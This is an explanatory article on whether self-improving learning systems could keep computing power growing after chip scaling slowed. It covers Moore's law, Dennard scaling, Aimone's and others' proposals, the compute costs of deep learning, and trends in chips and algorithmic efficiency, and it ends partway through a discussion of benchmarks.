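# Self-improving learning systems and the idea that deep-learning networks could keep computing power growing

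## Computing power and why chip progress came into question

Self-improving learning systems are computer programs that learn from data and also improve themselves or help build better successors. In the 2010s, when chip improvement was slowing, several engineers and futurists proposed that networks of learning systems could replace better chips as the source of growth in computing power. The proposal depends on two independent claims, that chips were running out of room to improve and that learning software could make up the shortfall. "Computing power" also covers several quantities, which grow for different reasons.

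### What a neural network computes

The learning systems in question are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values inside it, its weights. It works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, adds an offset to each sum and passes the result through a simple function (one that replaces negative numbers with zero, for instance). The list that comes out is the input to the next layer. In C++Now's *MatMul Part1* (2025), a set of conference slides on fast matrix multiplication, a whole layer fits on one line:

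$$x_{l} = f(W_{l}\,x_{l-1} + b_{l})$$

Here $x_{l-1}$ is the incoming list, $W_l$ is the table (matrix) of weights, $b_l$ holds the offsets and $f$ is the simple function. Multiplying by $W_l$ takes almost all of the computation.

Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this for a very large number of examples. Running the network, also called inference, turns new inputs into outputs without changing the weights. The computing for training is done before anyone uses the model, while each use adds to the total computing needed for inference.

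Both consist of the same kind of arithmetic, so engineers count both in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a single pass through the layer takes about 2 million FLOP. A training step takes roughly three times as much per example, since working out the corrections requires about twice the arithmetic of the pass. The count is the same on a laptop as in a data centre, but the time differs, so hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning, ran on two graphics cards, which C++Now lists at about 1.58 trillion FLOP per second each.

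### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. For decades, chips got faster because transistors got smaller. Two regularities described this trend, and people often confuse them.

Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated how many components per chip would minimize the cost of each component. That number was then about 50 and had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version that became famous. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, report that the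 law began to slip around 2000 and that by 2018 chips were about 15-fold behind it, a lag of nearly eight years at one doubling every two years.

Dennard scaling allowed a chip's components to all switch quickly without overheating, which a higher component count alone does not guarantee. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) described how to shrink a transistor by dividing all its dimensions and voltages by some factor κ, and multiplying by κ the concentration of the impurity atoms that control how the silicon conducts. They built devices with κ = 5, and the measured behaviour closely matched the prediction.

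The benefit shows up in the heat. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) writes the power that a chip draws per unit of area as a product of four terms, and a typical generation of chips had κ of about 1.4:

| Term | Change per generation | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching circuits (gates) per unit of area | κ² | about 2 |
| Capacitance of each gate (the charge it must move, per volt) | 1/κ | about 0.7 |
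| Clock rate (ticks per second) | κ | 1.4 |
| Supply voltage, squared | 1/κ² | about 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area (the product) | 1 | 1 |

Under ideal scaling, each generation would put twice as many gates in the same space and run them 1.4 times as fast, for about 2.8 times the switching per second, without making the chip hotter. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues note that in practice designers had doubled clock rates each generation, and that power density had risen 30-fold as a result. Falling voltage had still offset much of the increase in power.

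### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its control electrode, the gate, passes a threshold, and to stay fast at a lower supply voltage it needs a lower threshold. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How sharply a transistor turns off depends on temperature, and making it smaller does not help. Dennard and colleagues had pointed this out in 1974, when leakage was too small to matter much outside memory chips. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that chipmakers eventually hit two limits: voltages were hard to push below 1 volt, and the insulating layer under the gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

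The same four-term product shows that power per unit of area rises by κ², doubling every generation, if the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales. If the clock rate also stays fixed, it still rises by κ, or about 1.4-fold, so each generation of chips runs hotter when all the transistors work at once. Designers responded by holding clock rates down and switching off idle parts of the chip, a practice known as "dark silicon".

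Sources date the breakdown of Dennard scaling differently. Writing in 2005, Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage had barely changed since the 130-nanometre generation of chips, and they called power "the number one problem in modern chip design". Hennessy and Patterson say that Dennard scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. Around 2005 is a fair date for the change in design practice, at least. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues observe in *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (2011) that since 2005 designers had used their extra transistors to add cores (complete processors side by side on one chip) instead of concentrating on making a single core faster.

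Adding cores saves energy because slower circuits can run at lower voltage. As Horowitz and colleagues explain, two units at half speed do the same work as one unit at full speed while using less power. Energy per operation is proportional to the square of the voltage, so if half speed allows a 30% lower voltage, each operation uses about half as much energy.

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that must run one step after another limits the gain from extra processors. If that part takes 10% of the running time, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast. Even if it takes only 1%, the formula gives a speed-up of about 39 with 64 cores (Hennessy and Patterson put it at about 35). Their chart of processor speed on ordinary programs shows annual growth falling from 52% in the best period to 23% after Dennard scaling ended, then to 12%, and finally to 3%, a doubling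 every 20 years.

Neural networks avoid much of this problem. Every number that comes out of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on different sums at the same time. Graphics processors already had many such units, and Google went further with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks that it has used since 2015. The first TPU performs 65,536 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick. Hennessy and Patterson report that, on a weighted average of six common tasks in Google's data centres, it was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and used less than half the power. In the 2010s, growth in transistor counts slowed, and growth in the speed of ordinary programs slowed even more, but progress in chips for neural networks did not slow in the same way. However, some of the TPU's gain came from specialisation, which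 designers cannot repeat indefinitely.

### Four meanings of "computing power"

People use "computing power" to mean several different quantities, which a hypothetical example can separate. Suppose someone owns 1,000 chips, each capable of at most 100 trillion FLOP per second, and their training program performs useful arithmetic on each chip at 40% of that maximum rate. The program's utilisation is then 40%.

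| Quantity | Value in the example | One way to double it | Does it take a better chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput: the most operations per second that the design allows | 100 trillion FLOP per second per chip | Design a chip that performs 200 trillion | Yes |
| Used throughput: peak throughput times utilisation | 40 trillion FLOP per second per chip | Rewrite the program so that utilisation rises to 80% | No |
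| Total installed: peak throughput added up over all machines | 100 quadrillion FLOP per second | Buy another 1,000 identical chips | No, but it takes more chips, electricity and money |
| Effective compute: physical compute times algorithmic efficiency, relative to a base year | About 35 quintillion FLOP for one chip over ten days, with efficiency set at 1 | Find a training method that reaches the same performance with half the arithmetic | No |

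A server's peak throughput is the product of hardware factors that no program can change. Lecture slides from UC Riverside give the example of a rented server with two chips, each with nine cores. Each core performs 16 operations per clock tick at 2.9 billion ticks per second, so the server's peak is about 835 billion FLOP per second.

Effective compute differs from the other measures because it partly measures results. With the better training method, the chip in the example still performs 35 quintillion operations in ten days, but those operations achieve what 70 quintillion would have achieved in the base year. The figure holds only for the task and level of performance chosen for the comparison. A method that halves the operations needed to train a language model may do nothing for a weather forecast. The claim that learning systems will keep computing power growing could therefore be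 true of effective compute for AI but false for everything else that computers do.

### The ceiling on utilisation

Better programs can raise used throughput only as far as peak throughput. If a program runs at utilisation $u$, the largest possible gain is a factor of $1/u$, which is 2.5 at 40% utilisation and 1.25 at 80%. A factor of 2.5 is about 1.3 doublings. At the two-year pace of Moore's law, chips achieved that in under three years and then kept improving. The limit is the same whether a human engineer or an AI system writes the program.

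Much larger software gains do occur, and they fit the same rule. Slides from MIT CSAIL describe ten versions of a matrix multiplication program. The first, written in Python, took 21,042 seconds and used less than a thousandth of one per cent of the machine's peak. The ninth took 0.39 seconds, a speed-up of 53,292 times, or nearly 16 doublings. It reached 41.7% of peak, slightly better than the 40.1% reached by Intel's own library, so further tuning could add at most a factor of 2.4. The gain was so large because the first version was so inefficient. Hennessy and Patterson cite a similar experiment with a speed-up of more than 62,000 times. They warn that it exaggerates the usual gap, though they think factors of 100 to 1,000 are likely for many programs. These experiments used ordinary processors, and AI developers, who pay heavily for their chips, have strong reasons to start from something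 better than plain Python.

Utilization usually cannot reach 100% in practice, because arithmetic units spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. This ceiling does not limit the gains from reformulating programs to need less arithmetic. Horowitz and colleagues consider such reformulations the most powerful way to save energy, with possible gains of orders of magnitude, but note that they are specific to the application. In the fourfold scheme, these gains belong to effective compute.

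Lower-precision arithmetic is a borderline case between software and hardware improvements. A computer can store a number in 32 bits (binary digits), or less accurately in 16 or 8, and neural networks still work well with the less accurate numbers. Hennessy and Patterson write that running a network regularly uses integers of 4, 8 or 16 bits, and that 16 bits often suffice for training. Programmers can choose a shorter format by changing the program, but on a chip without circuits for that format, this mainly saves memory and reduces data traffic to and from it, without speeding up the arithmetic. The TPU gained from 8-bit numbers because its designers had built 8-bit multipliers into the chip.

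Using fewer bits per number makes speed gains harder to attribute. Chipmakers quote a separate peak for each format, so a program that moves from 16 bits to 8 may double its speed while its utilisation stays at 40%, because the peak has doubled too. (Strictly, operations on 8-bit integers are not floating-point operations.) An engineer could fairly credit the gain to the program or to the chip, and it usually requires both. Such gains are also limited, because there are only five halvings from 32 bits to a single bit.

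## The proposal that learning networks could take over from better chips

Better-tuned programs could not replace the doublings that smaller transistors used to bring. From 2015 on, several people made the larger claim that neural networks could become a new source of growth in computing power, though they had different mechanisms in mind. Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories (a US government research laboratory), expected computers to acquire their software by learning. John Smart, a futurist, expected people to stop designing machine intelligence from the top down. Brad Aimone, who worked on neural computing at Sandia, expected brain research to supply one new kind of algorithm after another.

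### Origins in the search for a successor to silicon

No single person clearly originated the idea. The engineers' association IEEE was already running an initiative called Rebooting Computing, whose members looked for a way back to exponential growth. AIwire's *IEEE: Computing 'Earthquake' Needed As Scaling Stalls* reports that brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") computing was one of several candidates there, along with quantum computing, approximate computing and new ways of combining memory with storage. According to the IEEE Computer Society, DeBenedictis helped edit a 2015 issue of the magazine *Computer* on the subject. In that issue, *Computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf and Leland, 2015) set a demanding standard for any successor, which industry must be able to manufacture economically at scale and which must offer "an exponential improvement path".

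In October of the same year, Williams and DeBenedictis (2015), in *OSTP Nanotechnology‐Inspired Grand Challenge*, told the White House science office that a better understanding of how brains process information would "create a new exponential growth path for computing technology". They listed Aimone among their reviewers. DeBenedictis's and Aimone's versions of the claim therefore come from the same laboratory and partly from the same conversation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

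Williams and DeBenedictis also compared the energy use of brains and computers. They estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second on 20 watts, or 20 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation. The supercomputer they projected for 2025 would use about a thousandth of that per bit operation. They admitted that equating the two kinds of operation was simplistic, but concluded that the brain's advantage lies in what its operations accomplish, not in how little energy each one uses. The growth they hoped for would therefore come mostly from better results per operation, which would increase effective compute but not peak throughput.

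Williams and DeBenedictis suggested that a machine could remember that it had solved a similar problem before and recall the answer. They wrote that such strategies could "dramatically exceed any thermodynamic or other limits to computational efficiency". If 90% of the questions a machine receives are repeats, and looking up an old answer takes almost no computation, the machine can answer ten times as many questions with the same amount of arithmetic. The chip still performs no more operations per second than before, though the saving is easy to confuse with a faster chip. The gain in this example cannot exceed tenfold, and the machine breaks no physical limit, because the limits apply to operations that it now skips.

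### Automatic programming, natural intelligence and networks of machines

DeBenedictis proposed in *Rebooting Computers as Learning Machines* (June 2016) that artificial neural networks could replace Moore's law as the technological driver of computing, through a process akin to automatic programming. He added that physics and computer architecture would still matter. According to the US standards institute's notice for a talk he gave that year (NIST, 2016), applications might grow more sophisticated "essentially due to the computer auto-programming software", and only partly because of more efficient logic circuits.

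In ordinary programming, a person works out the rules for a task and writes them down. A learning network is trained on examples instead. A company that wants software to read handwriting can collect labelled samples rather than write rules for every shape of every letter. If training works for more tasks each year, a computer of fixed speed becomes more useful each year.

That is a plausible account of why learning is valuable, but it leaves two gaps. DeBenedictis describes growth in the computer's utility, which has no agreed unit. Also, nothing inherent in the process makes the gains compound. Learning to read handwriting doesn't make a network better at training the next one, so each new application needs new examples, more computing and usually more human work.

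Smart's version comes closer to self-improvement but is also the least developed. *Why the death of Moore's Law could give birth to more human-like machines* (Perlongo, 2016) reports that he told WIRED the end of Moore's law would allow a jump from "artificial" machine intelligence, which humans engineer from the top down, to "natural" machine intelligence. Perlongo's summary does not explain how slower progress in chips would lead to this jump. Williams and DeBenedictis supplied a possible mechanism. They argued that the industry was so busy exploiting shrinking transistors that it neglected other ways to improve computers, and that the end of easy gains would push developers to explore them. This is a fair point about incentives, but a stronger incentive to look for alternatives doesn't make it more likely that good ones exist.

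Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive of the graphics-chip company Nvidia, proposed a commercial variant that relied on networks of machines. In a 2016 talk, he predicted that computing would increase at the "product of Moore's Law and Metcalfe's Law", according to steve.blog's *Jen-Hsun Huang, CEO of NVIDIA, carrying the torch for Moore's Law*. Metcalfe's law holds that a network's value grows roughly with the square of its number of members, because the number of possible connections does. If the number of connected machines rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the number of possible pairs rises about 100-fold, but the machines together perform only ten times as many operations. The connections may well be valuable (cars could share what they learn about roads, for example), but the product of the two laws is neither a count of operations nor a measurement of performance. Nvidia also sold the chips that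 Huang expected the world to need.

### Aimone's argument

*Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (Aimone, 2017) makes the fullest case for this proposal. Its argument has four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true: materials have little room left to improve, brain-inspired algorithms can gain new abilities one after another, modules do more together than separately, and better computing in turn advances brain research.

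Aimone argued that materials are near their limit. He expected perhaps two or three more generations of smaller transistors, and said that alternatives such as carbon nanotubes and superconducting circuits have theoretical limits only slightly better than those of silicon. The history of supply voltage and clock rates supports him on miniaturisation, but that does not mean hardware as a whole had little room to improve. Williams and DeBenedictis calculated that their projected 2025 machine would use about 20 attojoules per bit operation, while the theoretical minimum for an irreversible operation at room temperature is about 2.9 zeptojoules. The difference is a factor of nearly 7,000, or almost 13 doublings. They also pointed out that computers spend orders of magnitude more time and energy on moving data than on logic. Engineers may never achieve much of this potential improvement, but the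 fact that it exists weakens the argument that algorithms must take over because transistors will stop shrinking.

**Neural algorithms can gain new abilities in succession.** Aimone set out a sequence that starts with deep learning, which he compared to the brain's early sensory regions. Next come networks that handle time, as in video and sound, and then networks in which expectations influence perception. These are followed by algorithms for memory and control, modelled on regions such as the hippocampus, and algorithms for reasoning, modelled on the prefrontal cortex. The last class, self-organising algorithms, would automate the development of other neural algorithms. Only at this stage would machines improve machines, since human scientists make the discoveries in all the earlier ones.

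Aimone's main evidence was the growth of neuroscience data. The number of neurons that researchers can record in a single experiment had grown exponentially for decades, and the US BRAIN Initiative was aiming for a million at once in awake animals. But brain data are useful to computing only if someone turns them into algorithms, and Aimone's own examples weaken his case. He acknowledged that deep learning's developers had mostly used neuroscience concepts from the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers had studied the hippocampus about as thoroughly as the visual cortex, yet what they learned had almost no influence on research into computer memory.

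Later progress mostly did not come from new neuroscience either. Machine-translation researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and one of its main advantages was faster training on parallel hardware. Aimone has a stronger case with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He credited DeepMind, a company with cognitive neuroscientists among its founders, with bringing it successfully into machine learning. Reinforcement learning does draw on the study of brains and behaviour, but the idea is old and did not come from the many new recordings on which his forecast rests. Neural networks later acquired abilities from his list, such as handling speech and other sequences, so his forecast of a succession has held up better than his account of its source.

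**Combined modules do more than they do separately.** Aimone imagined attaching a fast learner, modelled on the hippocampus and able to learn from a single example, to a conventional deep network. The network could then keep adapting after its initial training and stay useful for longer, which lowers what he called the amortised cost, the cost spread over the system's useful life. For example, if a module let a network that needs retraining every year go four years between training runs, the yearly training cost would fall to a quarter, ignoring the cost of the module. But that gain happens only once. Steady exponential growth would require continually finding modules that each multiply the benefit again, and Aimone offered no evidence on how often that would happen.

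**Better computing yields better algorithms.** The feedback loop is the most ambitious part of the proposal, and it works as follows:

1. Smaller, cheaper electronics improve the sensors that record neural activity, and better computers improve the analysis.
2. Neuroscientists collect far more data and use them to develop and test theories of what brain circuits compute.
3. Computer scientists turn those theories into new algorithms and chip designs.
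4. The new algorithms and chips improve computing, including the tools for the next round of brain research.

Moore's law itself drives the first step. Aimone noted the irony that neuroscience owed much of its progress in sensors to the miniaturisation whose end he was predicting. If miniaturisation stops, keeping the loop going will depend more on better algorithms. Aimone had a partial answer. He expected data analysis and storage to limit large maps of neural wiring before sensors did, and better algorithms could help with the analysis. The second and third steps are harder to speed up because they depend on people who understand both fields, and Aimone wrote that there were few of them.

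A real feedback loop can also fade. If a 10% improvement in computing leads, by way of neuroscience, to a further 5% improvement, then another 2.5%, and so on, the total gain approaches slightly more than 20%. Growth continues only if each round produces about as much improvement as the previous one, and nobody had measured how much each round produces.

### Polynomial benefits and one-off gains

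Aimone was more careful than his title suggests. He asked whether neural computing would allow continued exponential scaling or would be a "one-off" gain in something like power efficiency. He thought a one-off gain would deserve the attention of some specialists but would not justify redirecting the whole computing industry. He argued for continued scaling but did not claim to have shown that it would happen, and he wrote that this future was "by no means" assured.

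He also thought the most likely benefits were polynomial trade-offs between energy, space and time, and doubted that neural designs would be fundamentally more powerful than existing computers on general tasks. "Polynomial" describes how the saving depends on the size of the problem. If a conventional method needs n³ steps for a problem of size n and a neural one needs n², then with n = 1,000 the neural method takes a thousandth as many steps. Switching methods brings that saving only once, so the following year's computers do not get another factor of 1,000 from the same idea. Quantum computers, by contrast, offer exponential savings on a few tasks, such as factoring large numbers.

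Polynomial savings are compatible with exponential growth over time. If researchers found a new saving of similar proportion every few years, computing would grow exponentially from one decade to the next. But that growth would come entirely from the steady arrival of discoveries, which no single neural algorithm guarantees. Aimone closed by arguing that steady discoveries are commercially desirable because industry invests more readily in a technology that keeps producing returns than in one with "a single bolus of return". He also thought that the difficulty of turning brain research into products would make the returns gradual. Slow translation would spread the benefits out, but it gives little indication of how large they would be.

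### No doubling rate

None of these accounts gives a doubling time for learning networks. Moore's 1965 forecast gave a quantity, a rate and a date, so anyone could check it in 1975 by counting components. Aimone conceded that nothing comparable exists for neural algorithms. For example, he saw no obvious basis for comparing a network that classifies images with an algorithm that locates sounds, and thought FLOP per second made little sense as a measure of what such algorithms achieve.

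Aimone did suggest a more concrete measure, the amount of high-quality training data an algorithm needs, which could have made the proposal testable. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples, so an algorithm that reaches the same accuracy from half the examples needs about half the computing, if the network size and the number of passes over the data stay the same. Researchers could track the amount of data needed for a fixed task from year to year, but Aimone did not report any such series.

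Without a fixed measure, it is easy to confuse the claim that computers will be able to do more with the claim that computing power will keep growing. DeBenedictis moved openly between the two. In *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017), he called Moore's law a fluid idea whose definition changes over time, so that it cannot end and only takes new forms. This may be right as a description of how the industry uses the phrase, but it is empty as a forecast, because no observation could count against a law that people redefine whenever the old measure stalls. Aimone also changed the subject openly, writing that the ideal computer might be one that handles large amounts of data at low power, not one that performs more FLOP. Once he sets FLOP aside, the word "exponential" in his title no longer refers to any quantity.

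On a charitable reading, all these authors were forecasting growth in effective compute only for the tasks that learning systems do well. Interpreted this way, the proposal is coherent and could be true.

### The objection that deep learning consumes computing

Hill and Hager (2017), two computer scientists writing for the Computing Community Consortium, described machine learning as a source of new demand that was driving innovation in chips. This is a more awkward problem for the proposal, because a technology that needs ever more computing seems an odd replacement for better chips.

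Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, put numbers on this. They began with a theoretical argument. Large networks work well when they have more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow along with the data. Since training cost depends on the product of the two, it grows at least with the square of the number of examples, n. Statistical theory also implies that, in general, a typical prediction error shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data, four times the weights and 16 times the computing. With performance defined as the inverse of the error,

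$$\text{computing} \propto \text{performance}^4$$

at best. They illustrated the price of flexibility with a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 candidate variables mattered. A model that already knew the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that had to consider all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation, a technique that discourages a model from using variables it doesn't need, cut this to 175, but it saved much less computing than data.

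They then compared real systems with the theoretical minimum. From 1,058 research papers and other benchmark sources, they collected error rates and any reported information about computing. They used two measures of computing: the operations in a single pass through the network, and the "hardware burden", the number of processors times their speed times the training time. They found the exponent by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of error and computing. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the slope was −0.11, which means that computing grew with about the ninth power of performance. The last column below is calculated from the exponents.

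| Task and measure | Estimated exponent | Computing needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16 times |
| Image classification, operations per pass | 9 | about 500 times |
| Image classification, hardware burden | about 14 | about 16,000 times |
| Question answering, hardware burden | 7.7 | about 200 times |
| Object detection, named-entity recognition and translation, hardware burden | around 50 | about 10¹⁵ times |

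The exponents are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent of 9 runs from 7 to 13.9, and computing explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. An exponent of 50 probably reflects a few systems that used a lot of computing for small improvements more than it reflects any law of nature. Even so, all the well-measured estimates are well above 4.

Chips could not keep up with such requirements. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used in leading systems grew about tenfold per year from 2012 to 2019, while the move to graphics processors had brought a total gain of about 35-fold. Developers made up much of the difference by running more machines for longer. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five or six days in 2012. NoisyStudent, the leading image classifier of 2019, trained on about 1,000 of Google's TPUs for six days. Thompson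 and colleagues projected that cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take another 100,000-fold increase in computing and cost about $100 billion on the hardware of the time.

That projection depends heavily on the exponent. The factor of 100,000 corresponds to an exponent of about 14, the hardware-burden estimate. With an exponent of 9, the same improvement would take about 1,800 times the computing, and at the theoretical minimum of 4, only 28 times. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, which described the data about equally well but raised the requirement to 10 trillion times. They did not expect anyone to perform these calculations, and concluded that progress would stall unless deep learning became much more efficient.

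The best reply to the objection comes from a robustness check in the same paper. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to the ImageNet analysis to allow for better algorithms, they found that three years of algorithmic progress was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing. That is a doubling about every 11 months, compared with every two years under Moore's law. At that pace, better algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by 1,800 in about ten years and by 100,000 in 15. Deep learning can use more computing every year and also get more out of each operation, so its growing use of computing does not show that effective compute has stopped growing.

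Thompson and colleagues cautioned that the improvement might mostly reduce the computing needed to reach existing levels of performance and do less for the best systems, and that finding better algorithms might itself take more computing. The estimate also comes from one simple model of one benchmark, and it measures progress from all sources, presumably mostly human researchers. It therefore supports the idea that better algorithms can make up for slower improvement in chips, but gives little support to the idea that learning networks would produce those algorithms.

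The closest thing to that in Thompson and colleagues' survey was neural architecture search, in which a program looks for better network designs by training and comparing many candidates. They thought it was often quite successful, but the search itself took a lot of computation. Whether it saves computation overall depends on how often people use the result. If a search takes as much computation as 1,000 ordinary training runs and finds a design that halves the computation needed for training, it breaks even only after 2,000 later runs. Thompson and colleagues noted that the computation needed for a search was falling towards that of ordinary training. If a search took only as much as a single run, the same discovery would break even after two later runs.

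## What has driven growth: more chips, better chips and better algorithms

Whether better algorithms can take over from better chips depends partly on how much each has contributed so far. The effective compute behind a trained model is a product of five factors:

$$\text{effective compute} = N \times p \times u \times t \times A$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ the peak throughput of each chip, $u$ the utilisation, $t$ the length of the training run and $A$ the algorithmic efficiency. The product of the first four is the physical compute, the number of operations the chips perform. The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. A developer who uses 1.6 times as many chips each year, each 1.6 times as fast, gets about 2.6 times the throughput.

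### Physical compute

The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, growth would have been 1.4-fold a year.

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for leading models since 2018. The table's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the last two columns are calculated from the median growth rates.

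| Factor | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 16 months | 40% |
| Length of training | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 20 months | 33% |
| Performance per chip | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 24 months | 27% |

Utilisation may also have risen about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out of its breakdown of growth.

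Performance per chip doubled every two years, the same pace as in the best-known version of Moore's law. So the engineers who expected chips to run out of room to improve in the 2010s have so far been wrong about this kind of chip.

Data on machines show a similar pattern to data on models. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected information on about 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and 2025. Peak throughput grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Summit, the leading system in 2019, had 27,648 chips. Colossus, which the AI company xAI was running in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's throughput. It therefore had about seven times as many chips, and each was at least about seven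 times as fast. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by 1.38-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues think chips in the leading systems improved faster because the owners buy the best ones available.

Some of the improvement per chip came from using more electricity. The leading systems' power needs doubled every year while their chip count grew 1.6-fold, so power per chip rose about 1.25-fold a year. Throughput per watt improved by only 1.34-fold a year, doubling every 2.4 years. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year. If these trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint.

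Longer training runs add to the total number of operations but not to the number per second, and they have a limit of their own. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms, so a very long run can lose to a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day. Suppose that technology improves at a continuous rate $g$ per year and that a run uses whatever was available when it started. For a fixed finishing date, its effective compute is then proportional to

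$$t\,e^{-gt}$$

which is largest when $t = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. That makes $g$ equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length about 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. On current trends, training runs will get there around 2027, though the 90% interval runs from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

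Chip production may not allow that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs have grown faster than this supply. This can continue for a while because the leading developers probably control less than half of all AI computing power, but Epoch AI points out that the growth of training runs will depend more directly on total chip production once they use a much larger share of it. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre is still rising, and has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

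Chips are still improving, too. Performance per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. A shift to newer designs can also raise the average chip's performance within a single quarter. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPUs by the chipmaker Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped was about a fifth faster.

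### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from results. They choose a level of performance and compare the computing used by the first method to reach it with the least that any later method needs. If the first method took 1,000 units and a later one takes 250, efficiency has risen fourfold, or two doublings. Because the units are operations, not hours or dollars, faster chips do not affect the result.

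Researchers at OpenAI applied this method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They took AlexNet's 2012 accuracy as the fixed level and found that the computing needed to reach it had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have brought only an 11-fold gain over the same period. Later networks needed fewer passes through the training images and, in many cases, fewer operations per image.

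Even this simple measurement depends on the starting point. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The method also matters. Thompson and colleagues used a time trend and found a doubling about every 11 months for a similar task.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to data on 230 systems, 103 of them transformers. The statistical model relates a system's prediction error to its number of weights and amount of training data, and allows for methods improving over time. Researchers can then calculate how much extra computing an older method would need to match a newer one. The estimated total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold, a doubling about every eight months. The transformer accounted for about a sevenfold gain, or 20% of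 the total on a logarithmic scale.

Models grew larger while algorithms improved, so a statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten.

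Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around a different problem, which is that standard tests (benchmarks) wear out. Early models score close to zero on a hard test, and a few years later every new model scores close to 100%, so no single test covers a long period. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

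where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on it rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place models from different years on one scale.

They then related capability to the training compute $F_m$, in FLOP:

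$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

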